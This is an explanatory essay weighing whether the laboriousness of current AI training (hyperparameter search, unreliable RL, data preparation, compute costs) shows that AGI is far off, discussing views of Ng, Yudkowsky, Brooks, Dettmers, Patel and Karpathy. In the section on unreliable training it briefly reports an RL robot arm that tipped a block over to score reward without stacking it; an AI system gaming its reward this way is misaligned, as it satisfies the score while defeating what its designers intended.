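# Does the difficulty of building today's AI show that AGI is far off?

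## The argument and the work it appeals to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work. Some people in the field expect it within a few years, while others think it is decades or even centuries away. A timeline estimate is a predicted date for AGI's arrival, or a set of probabilities over possible dates.

Some practitioners, the people who build or train AI systems, have late estimates for AGI, and one reason they give is how hard the work is. Andrew Ng, who built AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave this reason in late 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*, he told NBC News that he looked at the complexity of the training recipes and at "how manual AI training and development is today", and saw no way that this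 alone would lead to AGI. The inference from "today's AI is hard to build" to "AGI is far off" is the argument from difficulty. Judging it requires some idea of what the work consists of.

### How training works

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. According to Discover's *Smart Robots are Still Far From Reach*, the idea dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts wrote an equation for a single neuron that turns weighted inputs into an output. A modern language model connects a huge number of such units and has billions of weights.

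The weights start out random, and a training run (one complete process of fitting a network to data) adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the computer feeds the network some examples, compares its outputs with the correct ones, and works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error.

A network with a single weight shows the mechanics. Suppose the output is w × x and the right answer for x = 2 is 6, so w should end up at 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. With the error measured as (wx − 6)², its slope with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x, which is −16 here. The rule is to multiply the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, so the shortfall drops from 4 to 2.4. Each step removes 40% of the remaining shortfall, so the next one reduces it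 to 1.44.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training rather than a value the network learns. In the example above, a learning rate of 0.001 leaves about 45% of the shortfall after a hundred steps. With 0.3, each step overshoots 6 and leaves the output further away than before. Simple algebra gives the best value for this example, 0.125, which reaches 6 in one step. No such formula exists for a network with billions of weights, so practitioners use rules of thumb and trial and error. They also have to choose, among other things, how many layers the network has, how many examples go into each step, and how heavily to penalise large weights. These choices interact. For example, a learning rate that suits small batches of examples may not suit large ones.

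Chance also affects the results. A network's starting weights are random, and usually so is the order of the training examples. The computer takes both from a stream of random-looking numbers, and one number, the random seed, determines the whole stream. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different networks, and one may score better by luck alone. A practitioner who sees one setting beat another by a point therefore can't tell much from a single run of each, and needs to repeat both with several seeds.

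By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every word or word-piece of text. A model with one billion weights, small by present standards, that trains on 20 billion word-pieces needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary processor doing 10¹¹ operations a second would take 38 years. A graphics processor (GPU) that keeps up 10¹⁴ a second would take two weeks. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw pictures, which requires doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at the same time. The amount of calculation used is called compute.

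### Counting the runs

A hyperparameter search trains a model repeatedly with different settings to find ones that work, and the number of runs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Five hyperparameters with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and running each combination with five random seeds takes 5,120 runs. If each run takes an hour on one GPU, the search takes 213 days on a single GPU, or a little over three days on 64. A sixth hyperparameter with four values would raise the total to 20,480 runs.

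Hardly anyone has to try every combination. One alternative is random search, which tries a random sample of them. Suppose a practitioner would be content with any combination in the best 5%. The chance that 60 random draws all miss that group is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, so 60 runs will find a good combination about 95 times in 100. Early stopping reduces the computation further by ending a run before its planned length, either because its results have stopped improving or because it trails the others. The practitioner could train all 60 candidates for a tenth of the full length (the equivalent of 6 full runs), train the best 12 to the end (another 10.8), and then repeat the best five with four new seeds each (20 more). The total is about 37 full runs instead of 5,120.

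Early stopping discards settings that start slowly but finish well. With one seed per candidate in the first round, a good combination can also drop out through bad luck. Still, a better procedure has reduced the compute by a factor of nearly 140, using the same GPUs for the same purpose.

The example also shows that "hard work" can mean either computation or human effort. A short script can launch 5,120 runs unattended, so they mostly take machine time and money. People spend their time deciding which five settings to vary, preparing data, and working out why a run failed. At the largest scale, a single run costs so much that even 37 are unaffordable, so practitioners tune small models and hope that the settings carry over.

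### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument from difficulty has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Getting present AI systems to work takes practitioners a great deal of labour.
2. AGI is much harder to build than any present system.
3. *Unstated:* the tools for building AI will stay much as they are.
4. Therefore AGI will take an enormous amount of further labour, and is decades away or more.

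Premises 1 and 2 are about amounts of work. Estimating a date also requires the rate at which the work gets done, and only premise 3 supplies one. That premise is easy to overlook because hardly anyone would state it. Ng described the opposite in Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers* (2019), where he said he regularly saw high-school students do things that would have won a best-paper award at an academic conference ten years earlier. In the same interview he put general intelligence perhaps hundreds or thousands of years off. The two remarks are consistent, because he based the second on the fact that nobody could see a clear way to general intelligence. But someone who has seen research become so much easier in ten years can hardly use this year's labour to estimate how much the next thirty years will need.

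A defender can weaken premise 3 and claim only that the tools improve but the remaining problems get harder at least as fast. This premise is much better, and evidence about research effort bears on it directly. But because it is a claim about trends, a practitioner's account of a gruelling month in the lab can't establish it.

Premise 2 also has a weakness. Most people would grant that AGI is harder to build than today's AI, but nobody can say with confidence how much harder without knowing how to build it.

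### Yudkowsky's three reasons

The best-known criticism of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, is mainly about whether any event will ever make it plain to everybody that AGI is near. Along the way he lists the reasons for a distant AGI that he finds in popular articles by heads of AI laboratories and people in similar positions:

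- A: the author does not know how to build AGI with present technology, or where to begin.
- B: the author finds the impressive things that modern AI does very hard to bring about. They take long hours of adjusting hyperparameters on racks of GPUs, and the public, which imagines that anyone can download some software and make a robotic car, is panicking too early.
- C: the author works with AI systems every day and sees how stupid they still are and how little common sense they have.

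Reason B is the argument from difficulty. Reason A is about a missing idea and Reason C is about missing abilities, and either could be true even if the daily work of building AI were easy.

Yudkowsky replies to B that the difficulty of work with this year's tools doesn't show what will be difficult with later ones. Suppose the head of a laboratory says that AGI is fifty years off because the work is so slow. Yudkowsky thinks this figure reflects how long AGI feels as if it would take with today's methods, to a speaker who has not tried to imagine the methods of even five years on. He adds that engineers on leading projects will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what is easy, and that even Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright misjudged how near they were to success. He likens B to the attitude of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of useful energy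 from atoms in 1933, when splitting them was slow work at a laboratory bench.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had already used the Rutherford story in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Rutherford called the prospect "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case is striking, but it is a single example chosen because of how it turned out, so it doesn't show how often experts who find their work hard are wrong about how far off success is. Yudkowsky concedes as much when he notes that people also said "decades away" when powered flight really was decades away. His reply removes a reason for expecting a late date but doesn't support an early one. It also leaves A and C largely unaffected, since those who rely on them can accept that tools will improve and still doubt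 that better tools will supply the missing idea.

### Who argued this way?

Yudkowsky names no authors. Oren Etzioni, Ng, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks are four well-known researchers who fit his description. Each told the public between 2014 and 2017 that human-level AI was not close.

Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued mostly from C. He wrote in December 2014 that programs could not read elementary-school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests, and the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE) reproduced the passage in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Two years later, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described a $50,000 prize for software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above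 60% on the multiple-choice questions alone. He also argued from A, saying that researchers had not worked out how to turn text and images into something a machine could reason with.

Etzioni relied on a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for his estimate that human-level AI is at least 25 years away. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% of the 80 respondents chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose "never" and 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years. The most common answer had no upper limit, so it covered a forecast of 500 years as well as one of 26. Etzioni used the result as evidence about human-level AI, but according to Dafoe and Russell, the question was about superintelligence, which is a higher bar.

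Ng argued from A and C. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in early 2015, he said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that translation software had processed almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. According to Fortune (2017), he said in January 2017 that machines were bad at context and that too little was known about the human brain for him to conceive of computers learning to think. He did not complain in either place about how laborious his job was.

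There is less evidence about LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online forum thread ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and that people should discuss the risks but not act on them yet. The summary does not include his reason for thinking human-level AI was not near, so it is unclear whether he appealed to laborious work in those years. In late 2025, his reason was a version of C. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported his view that advanced models still lack a real understanding of how the world works.

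Brooks, a roboticist and the founder of Rethink Robotics, comes closest to B. His Robohub article *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) mostly argues for C. A network can sort pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, and a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, doesn't know that houses exist. But the article also discusses the labour AI takes. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years collecting millions of hand-written statements of common sense without producing a system that had even a simple understanding of the world. Winged aircraft had been flying for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and Brooks credited that success mainly to people working out the mathematics, helped by faster computers. He concluded that an AI with intentions and a real understanding of people would take "hard work from thousands of scientists and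 engineers" and most likely centuries. That is a different target from AGI as defined above, which needs no intentions of its own. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, praised the article for dispelling myths about current AI. In the same passage, it warned that people whose day job in "AI" is testing image-processing algorithms may be too quick to take anyone worried about the future for a naïve technophobe.

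Brooks (2017) went further in September, a month before Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that machine learning took "lots of human preparation by researchers or engineers": special code to process the input, special training data, and a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem. People miss this, he thought, because they picture a person learning when they hear that a machine "learns". More than 100 scientists worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Brooks used this appeal to labour to argue that the systems were narrow, because people had to rebuild them for every new task, which brings him back to C.

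He had also thought about better tools, so Yudkowsky's charge that the sceptics never do doesn't fit him well. By his account, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to develop, and nobody predicted its success. More such jumps might follow, but no law determines how often. That is a fair objection to extrapolating a smooth curve, but it gives less support to the claim that AGI is far off, because if nobody can say how often the jumps come, nobody can rule out one next year.

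A fifth researcher, Yoshua Bengio, who led a large deep-learning group in Montreal, gave all three reasons in one interview (Knight, 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*). He said that the field was "missing something big" (A) and that the machines were "still so stupid" (C). He also said that results that looked like magic came from many years of small advances, that people had to label images for self-driving cars in great detail, and that machine learning was a "painstaking, slow process" (B). He used that last phrase to describe how a machine acquires information from millions of examples, in answer to a question about AI improving itself. He gave no date for AGI.

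Reason B appears in public statements from those years, usually alongside other reasons. Neither Brooks nor Bengio argued from it alone that AGI is far off. They complained about preparing data and building something new for each task, whereas the author Yudkowsky describes is adjusting hyperparameters late into the night. Yudkowsky's target may be a composite of several people, perhaps drawn from conversation as much as from print.

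Later versions of the argument were more explicit. MIT Technology Review reported that Etzioni, speaking at a conference apparently held in 2018, said 99 percent of machine learning was still human work and pointed to the huge amounts of data that people had to label. The fullest recent version is Ng's letter of December 17, 2025, in The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI. Ng wrote that to make a language model good at one programming language or one area of medicine, researchers may have to find or generate a large amount of suitable text, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, he wrote, developers may have to build many training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring on which the model can practise. He expected many more years of hard work.

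Yet in the same letter Ng expected these piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress, so he doesn't take laborious work to mean slow progress. His argument depends more on his other observation, which is C with some A mixed in, that people generalise far more widely than models do from far less text and practice, partly by mechanisms that nobody yet understands. In February 2026 he still put AGI decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, though by AGI he means an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a stricter test than doing almost all economically valuable work.

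## What kind of difficulty is being reported

When practitioners say that AI is hard to build, they may mean at least four different things:

- Training is unreliable. Runs fail without an obvious cause, and good settings take many attempts to find.
- Training is expensive, in GPUs and in electricity.
- Models learn one skill at a time, and people have to prepare the material for each.
- Some necessary idea is missing, and nobody knows how to get to AGI without it.

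Yudkowsky's reason A covers missing ideas, and his reason B covers unreliability and expense. Teaching a model skills one at a time could fall under either, because it is laborious but may also be a sign that nobody knows how to make a model that learns for itself.

One way to tell these difficulties apart is to ask which would remain if the person complaining had free computing and a thousand tireless assistants. The expense would disappear, and unreliable training would become a nuisance, because the assistants could repeat every run and check every line of code. Teaching skills one by one would go much faster. But if an idea is missing, the assistants might well not find it.

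### Unreliable training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward instead of by worked examples. The system tries an action, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google Brain, described what working on deep RL was like so that newcomers would know what to expect.

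His first complaint was how much practice the systems needed. The best one of the time took about 18 million frames of play to match humans on Atari video games, going by its median score over 57 games. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours, for games that most people pick up in minutes. (It was also a fourfold improvement. The previous record was 70 million frames, and the well-known 2015 system had not got there after 200 million.)

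Results also depended on luck. Irpan trained a network to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest tasks available. After fixing all the bugs, he ran the same code ten times with different random seeds, and three of the runs failed.

Finding the bugs was the hard part. Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two to three weeks, but it took six, even though the paper's first author was an intern in the same lab and could answer his questions. Bugs are harder to identify when correct code also fails often, because a failed run is then weaker evidence of a bug. Suppose new code is equally likely to have a bug or not, and buggy code always fails. If correct code fails only 1% of the time, one failed run raises the probability of a bug from 50% to 99%. If correct code fails 30% of the time, one failed run raises it only to 77%, and it takes four failures in a row to get past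 99%. Bad settings can also make a run fail, and ruling them out takes more runs.

Choosing the reward was also difficult. In one project that Irpan describes, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block. The usual remedy was to add terms to the reward and adjust them until the arm did the task. Irpan found this unfulfilling and said he had never learned anything from doing it.

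Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, had a similar experience when he spent about six weeks getting a standard method, written from scratch, to succeed half the time. In a comment that Irpan quotes, he wrote that training on worked examples "wants to work", while "RL must be forced to work".

Henderson, Islam and colleagues had already measured the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained simulated robots to hop or run with four widely used RL algorithms, mostly changing one thing at a time and running each configuration with five seeds. Small changes made large differences to the scores. One algorithm scored about 2,790 on the hopping task with two layers of 64 units, and 61 with layers of 400 and 300. Three published implementations of another algorithm scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task with the same hyperparameters.

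Henderson and colleagues also ran one configuration ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard significance test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, which in an ordinary paper would be taken as proof that one method beats another. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a researcher who chooses the split can find one with a large difference. Irpan took the result as a warning about careful selection. Selection also occurs in published work, as Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the best few of their runs.

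Noise like this slows research, because some published improvements are due to luck and other people waste weeks trying to build on them. But Henderson and colleagues proposed remedies that don't require discovering anything about intelligence: more seeds, significance tests, shared code, and algorithms that adjust their own settings.

Irpan didn't conclude that AGI was far off. He saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time, and he borrowed Andrew Ng's description of having a lot of short-term pessimism and even more long-term optimism. When people asked whether RL could solve their problem, he would say no and tell them to ask again in a few years. He thought one plausible future was to use RL only as a last stage, on a network that had already learned a lot by other means. Language model developers later did this, and it eased many of the problems he had described.

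#### What training is like now

Training a language model is steadier than deep RL was in 2018, but it is still messy. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open AI models, gives an unusually frank account of training SmolLM3. It trained the model, which has 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion word-pieces of text.

The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are trial runs that change one thing at a time, because it could not reliably predict the results by reasoning alone. For example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text.

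The full run then went wrong four times. Within hours its speed collapsed because the shared storage had run short of space and was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. After the team fixed that, the speed kept dipping because the program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The team switched to another program, but it read long documents straight through without shuffling them, which made the error fluctuate.

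The last fault showed only after around 1 trillion word-pieces of training, when SmolLM3 was doing worse than an older model with little more than half as many weights. SmolLM3 was too big for one GPU, so the software split it across two, and it gave both parts the same random seed. Their starting weights were therefore correlated when they should have been independent. The team found the fault and fixed it with a few lines of code within a day of noticing the poor scores, but had to restart the run from the beginning.

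SmolLM3 took 437,760 GPU-hours in total, of which ablations, debugging and the restart accounted for 161,280, or 37%. At $2 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price, the whole project would cost about $875,000.

All four faults were in storage or software, and such faults occur in any large computing project. Finding them took skill and patience, but they don't seem to help predict whether AGI is five years away or fifty. The work also took less human labour than one might think from the story. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough GPUs could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, Meta's flagship in 2024.

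Sometimes clerical errors look like a lack of ability. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Tim Dettmers (2026), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes his early work on models that carry out programming tasks by themselves. He started with a small open model of 8 billion weights and tested it on SWE-bench, a set of bugs that people have reported in real software. The model fixed roughly 0% of them. He found that such models kept getting function names slightly wrong, so their commands failed and they gave up. He added a search that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. He then closed tags that the model had left open, which raised the score to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, scored 25%. The original score was therefore a very poor measure of how far the model was from being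 able to program.

#### How much compute goes on experiments

The largest developers spend a much bigger share on experiments than Hugging Face did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, so final runs took a minority of spending across very different budgets.

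The OpenAI figure comes from indirect evidence. Epoch AI, the research group that published all these estimates, started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reported costs were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, where the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final run from its size. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. For example, 60,000 GPUs running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million.

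Only part of the other 90% of OpenAI's spending went to trial and error. The rest paid for generating training text, basic research, and models that the company never released. Experiments also use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Still, suppose that all of it was trial and error, which OpenAI could have avoided with a perfect theory of which settings to use. Its final runs could then have been about ten times as large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that rate, a budget grows tenfold in about two years. By this rough measure, trial and error puts OpenAI two years behind a builder that had the same money and made no mistakes. The calculation leaves out researchers' time, and growth may slow, but a delay of this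 size can't turn an estimate of a few years into one of several decades.

### Expense in GPUs and energy

Money and electricity, unlike patience, can run out. Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 10, 2025) makes the fullest recent argument from physical limits.

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to the place where the arithmetic happens, and this gets more expensive as the distance grows. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic so cheap that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area.
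2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, because each improvement costs a multiple of the last.
3. Better GPUs used to supply that growth, but they have stopped improving much. In Dettmers's view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and the gains since then have come from features that a chip designer can add only once.
4. Developers therefore have to pay for the growth themselves, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

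Some invented numbers illustrate the third and fourth steps. Suppose the first gain in performance costs $1 billion, and each later gain takes ten times the compute of the one before. If GPUs do ten times as much per dollar by the time of each new gain, the cost stays at $1 billion. If GPUs don't improve per dollar, the cost rises to $10 billion, $100 billion and then $1 trillion, which hardly anyone can pay.

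Using fewer bits for each number is an example of a GPU improvement that runs out. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 lets a chip do roughly four times as many operations. But a number needs at least one bit, so at most two more halvings are possible, and Dettmers argues from his own research that there is little useful gain below about 4 bits.

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that the chips already in use could do much more. The biggest training runs often use only about 20% of their GPUs' theoretical computing capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10%. He also called models a lagging indicator, because the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware and the effects of the new clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs were not yet visible.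 Together AI sells GPU computing, so it has an interest in this view, but anyone who runs a large cluster can check the utilisation figures.

If utilisation is 20%, better software could raise it fivefold at most, and the real gain would be smaller because no large run gets near 100%. A fivefold gain is worth about a year and a half of growth at a tripling each year. If the resources needed grow exponentially, as Dettmers assumes, it covers about 70% of a single tenfold step. Better utilisation would therefore postpone his wall without removing it. The point about lagging models is more damaging, because Dettmers had offered the modest gains of 2025 as a sign that scaling was running out. If those models came from old hardware, they are weak evidence of what the new hardware can do.

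The first of Dettmers's "one, maybe two" years is now over, and construction is speeding up. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data-centre industries, counted 60 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction and forecast that 50 gigawatts would be added in 2027. It was less sure about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Money may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that the industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year. For scaling to continue, the total build-out would have to accelerate, which Epoch said would take "dramatic economic changes". Dettmers may therefore be right that the present rate of growth can't last much longer, though for reasons of finance and permits as much as chip design.

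A limit on spending doesn't show that AGI is far off. If compute grows quickly until 2028 and then levels off, scaling is most likely to produce AGI before then, and later progress has to come mostly from better methods. That slowdown would be a reason to lower the probability of AGI arriving in the early 2030s, but not the probability of it arriving in 2027.

The argument also depends on the claim that better methods won't get much more out of the same hardware. Dettmers makes this claim. He thinks the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is close to the best that physics allows. But elsewhere in the essay he praises small companies that have nearly caught up with the leaders on far fewer resources, and says one of them might build the best model if it innovates in ways other than scaling up. If so, there is still a lot to gain from better methods.

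He also argues from biology that human brains are as large as they can be, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support bigger ones. That may be true of people, but the limit doesn't apply to data centres. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible at a tiny fraction of the power that present systems draw. Nobody knows whether engineers can get anywhere near that with silicon, but the power use of today's systems reflects present methods.

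Dettmers also insists that AGI must be able to do physical work, and he thinks training data for robots is too expensive to collect. This argument doesn't depend on GPUs. It has some force even under a looser definition of AGI, because manual jobs make up a large part of economically valuable work.

When the two men met on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), they still disagreed about hardware but agreed about coding agents. Fu said that agents could now help even with GPU software, which he considers the hardest test. Dettmers, who had written that AGI would never happen, told listeners that they would be left behind if they didn't use agents.

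### Teaching one skill at a time

Two weeks before Ng's letter of December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made an argument about timing from the same piecemeal work that Ng described. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that a whole supply chain of companies now builds RL environments to teach models how to browse the web or write financial models in Excel. He found this hard to square with the belief that AGI is close, and put it as a dilemma:

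- If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, then teaching them all these skills beforehand is pointless.
- If they won't, then AGI is not near.

As it stands, this argument is only a charge of inconsistency against people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about the current scale-up of RL. It supports a late date for AGI only if we also assume that the laboratories know what is coming. Their purchases would then show that they don't expect on-the-job learning soon.

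"Pointless" is too strong. Suppose a set of environments costs $1 million, takes three months to improve a model, and then brings in $200,000 a month. It covers its cost after eight months. A laboratory that expects models to learn on the job in two years should still buy it, and so should one that thinks this is likely but isn't sure. A model that already knows Excel on its first day is also more useful than one that has to learn it at the customer's expense. People go to school even though they can learn at work. So the purchases show that laboratories don't expect on-the-job learning within a few months, which is a much weaker conclusion than Patel needs.

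Another reason to build environments, even if AGI is close, is to speed up research. A model that is very good at programming and running experiments might help researchers discover how models can learn on the job, and automatic scoring suits those skills well. But developers who plan to do this are also admitting that nobody has made that discovery yet.

The other half of the dilemma is stronger. Most jobs involve things that no general training could cover, such as how a particular company files its invoices, what a client dislikes, or why the last attempt failed. A worker who forgot all this every evening would not be very useful. If AGI means matching people at almost all economically valuable work, it probably needs some way to learn such things on the job.

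But it doesn't have to learn the way people do. A model can keep notes and reread them, and developers can retrain it often. Retraining now takes little compute in at least one area. Dettmers and his colleagues adapted an open model of 32 billion weights to a private collection of code with a couple of GPU-days of training, and it matched or beat the larger model that had generated its practice material. To produce that material without writing it by hand, the researchers picked functions at random from working code and told the larger model that there was a bug nearby. There was no bug, but the model made other sensible improvements while looking for one, and the records of its work made good practice material.

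Teaching skills separately can also be quick if enough people do it, because every copy of a model has whatever one copy has learned. Suppose the economy required 20,000 distinct skills, and a company could build environments for 20 of them a day at $50,000 each. It would finish in under three years and spend $1 billion, or 2% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. These numbers are invented, and many skills can't be scored automatically. It is also doubtful that the number of skills is fixed, because local knowledge changes all the time, and the list may grow as fast as anyone can work through it. The second half of Patel's argument holds only if the list is endless.

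#### Do environments teach more than their own task?

Both halves of the dilemma assume that an environment teaches only the skill it is built to train. If practice on many tasks produces general skill, building environments is one way to reach AGI.

There is some evidence that a single training environment can teach more than one skill. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as writing that models trained on automatically scored tasks, such as maths and code puzzles, develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, including breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back when something fails. Nobody wrote a separate environment for either habit. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models entirely to RL and other late-stage training on the same base model, GPT-4o. Improvement on that scale would be surprising if each environment taught only one skill, but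 SemiAnalysis doesn't separate general gains from gains on the kinds of task that OpenAI trained for.

Transfer is easier to see in Dettmers's small experiments. He looked for practice tasks that would also predict how well a model fixes bugs. In the best one, the model was given a summary of a function and had to find that function in a large body of code. Across several models, scores on this search task rose and fell almost exactly with scores on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing. Training on 500 examples made an 8-billion-weight model search nearly as well as the leading ones, but learning to fix the bugs took many more examples than learning to find them. The skill therefore transferred only partly, and both tasks were programming.

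Irpan had noticed something similar in 2018. He thought harder environments might "paradoxically be easier" to learn in. For example, training simulated robots on a wide variety of obstacles could make learning easier, because a system that faces many variations can't rely on the quirks of one.

A test on kinds of work absent from training would settle the question. A developer could train one model on environments from ten occupations and another on environments from fifty, then compare them on an occupation that neither had practised. If the broader model did much better and needed fewer examples to master the new job, the need for piecemeal teaching would go away as training broadened. If it gained nothing, Patel would be right about what environments can do. The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy, and it suggests that training generalises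 to some extent in those fields.

Patel doesn't take his argument as far as "decades away". In his essay's subtitle, as given in a crosspost on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". In an earlier essay, too, his main reason for doubting that AGI was imminent was that models don't learn on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to that essay at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical about many of its points. The field usually calls what Patel wants "continual learning", which means that a model goes on learning after its developers release it.

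### Missing ideas

In October 2012 Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, published a blog post called *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. The post was about a single photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor. Barack Obama stands behind him, pressing a foot on the scale, while the people around them laugh.

Karpathy listed what a viewer has to know to get the joke in the photo. Some of the people are reflections in a mirror. The man is standing on a scale, the president's foot on the scale adds to the reading, and the man can't see the foot. People worry about their weight, so he is about to be confused, and the others are laughing because they can foresee it. The scene is also funnier because presidents don't usually do this. A computer received only a grid of brightness values, and the programs of 2012 could at best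 name a few of the objects.

Even with a thousand assistants and free computing, Karpathy would not have known what to tell the assistants to do. His argument is therefore different from one about toil, and does not depend on slow runs, unlucky seeds or the price of GPUs. He suspected that a machine might need years of human-like experience in the world and a learning method that he could barely imagine.

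A missing idea is a better reason for a late estimate than a bad month in the lab, because more effort with the same methods may never supply it. But it doesn't give a date either. Suppose important ideas turn up at random, once every five years on average. If AGI needs one more, the chance of having it within five years is 63%. If it needs two, the chance is 26%, and if it needs three, 8%. So the estimate depends heavily on the number of missing ideas, which a person who can't see the way forward doesn't know. The rate is also uncertain. Unreliable training lowers it, because a researcher can test only half as many ideas if each test takes six weeks instead of three.

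The person may also be wrong about which idea is missing. In March 2023 Karpathy, then back at OpenAI, said the company had tried the photograph on its new model, GPT-4, and that the model had solved it. He added that his own post, or discussion of it, might have been in the training data, so the result isn't a clean test. Still, GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text and images, without a body or a childhood, which was not how he had pictured it happening in 2012.

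His later estimate has a different basis. In October 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said today's agents weren't intelligent enough, didn't handle images and other media well enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and forgot whatever people told them. He thought these problems were difficult but tractable. He based the ten years on a general feel for how long such things take, after about fifteen years in the field.

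By then Karpathy had a list of things to fix, whereas in 2012 he had hardly known where to begin. Some items look like engineering problems, such as using a computer, for which companies already build environments. Continual learning may still need a new idea. People therefore misuse his ten-year estimate when they quote it as proof that training is laborious or as a claim that AGI is out of reach. Karpathy pointed out that ten years was pessimistic by San Francisco standards but optimistic by those of people who doubt AI altogether.

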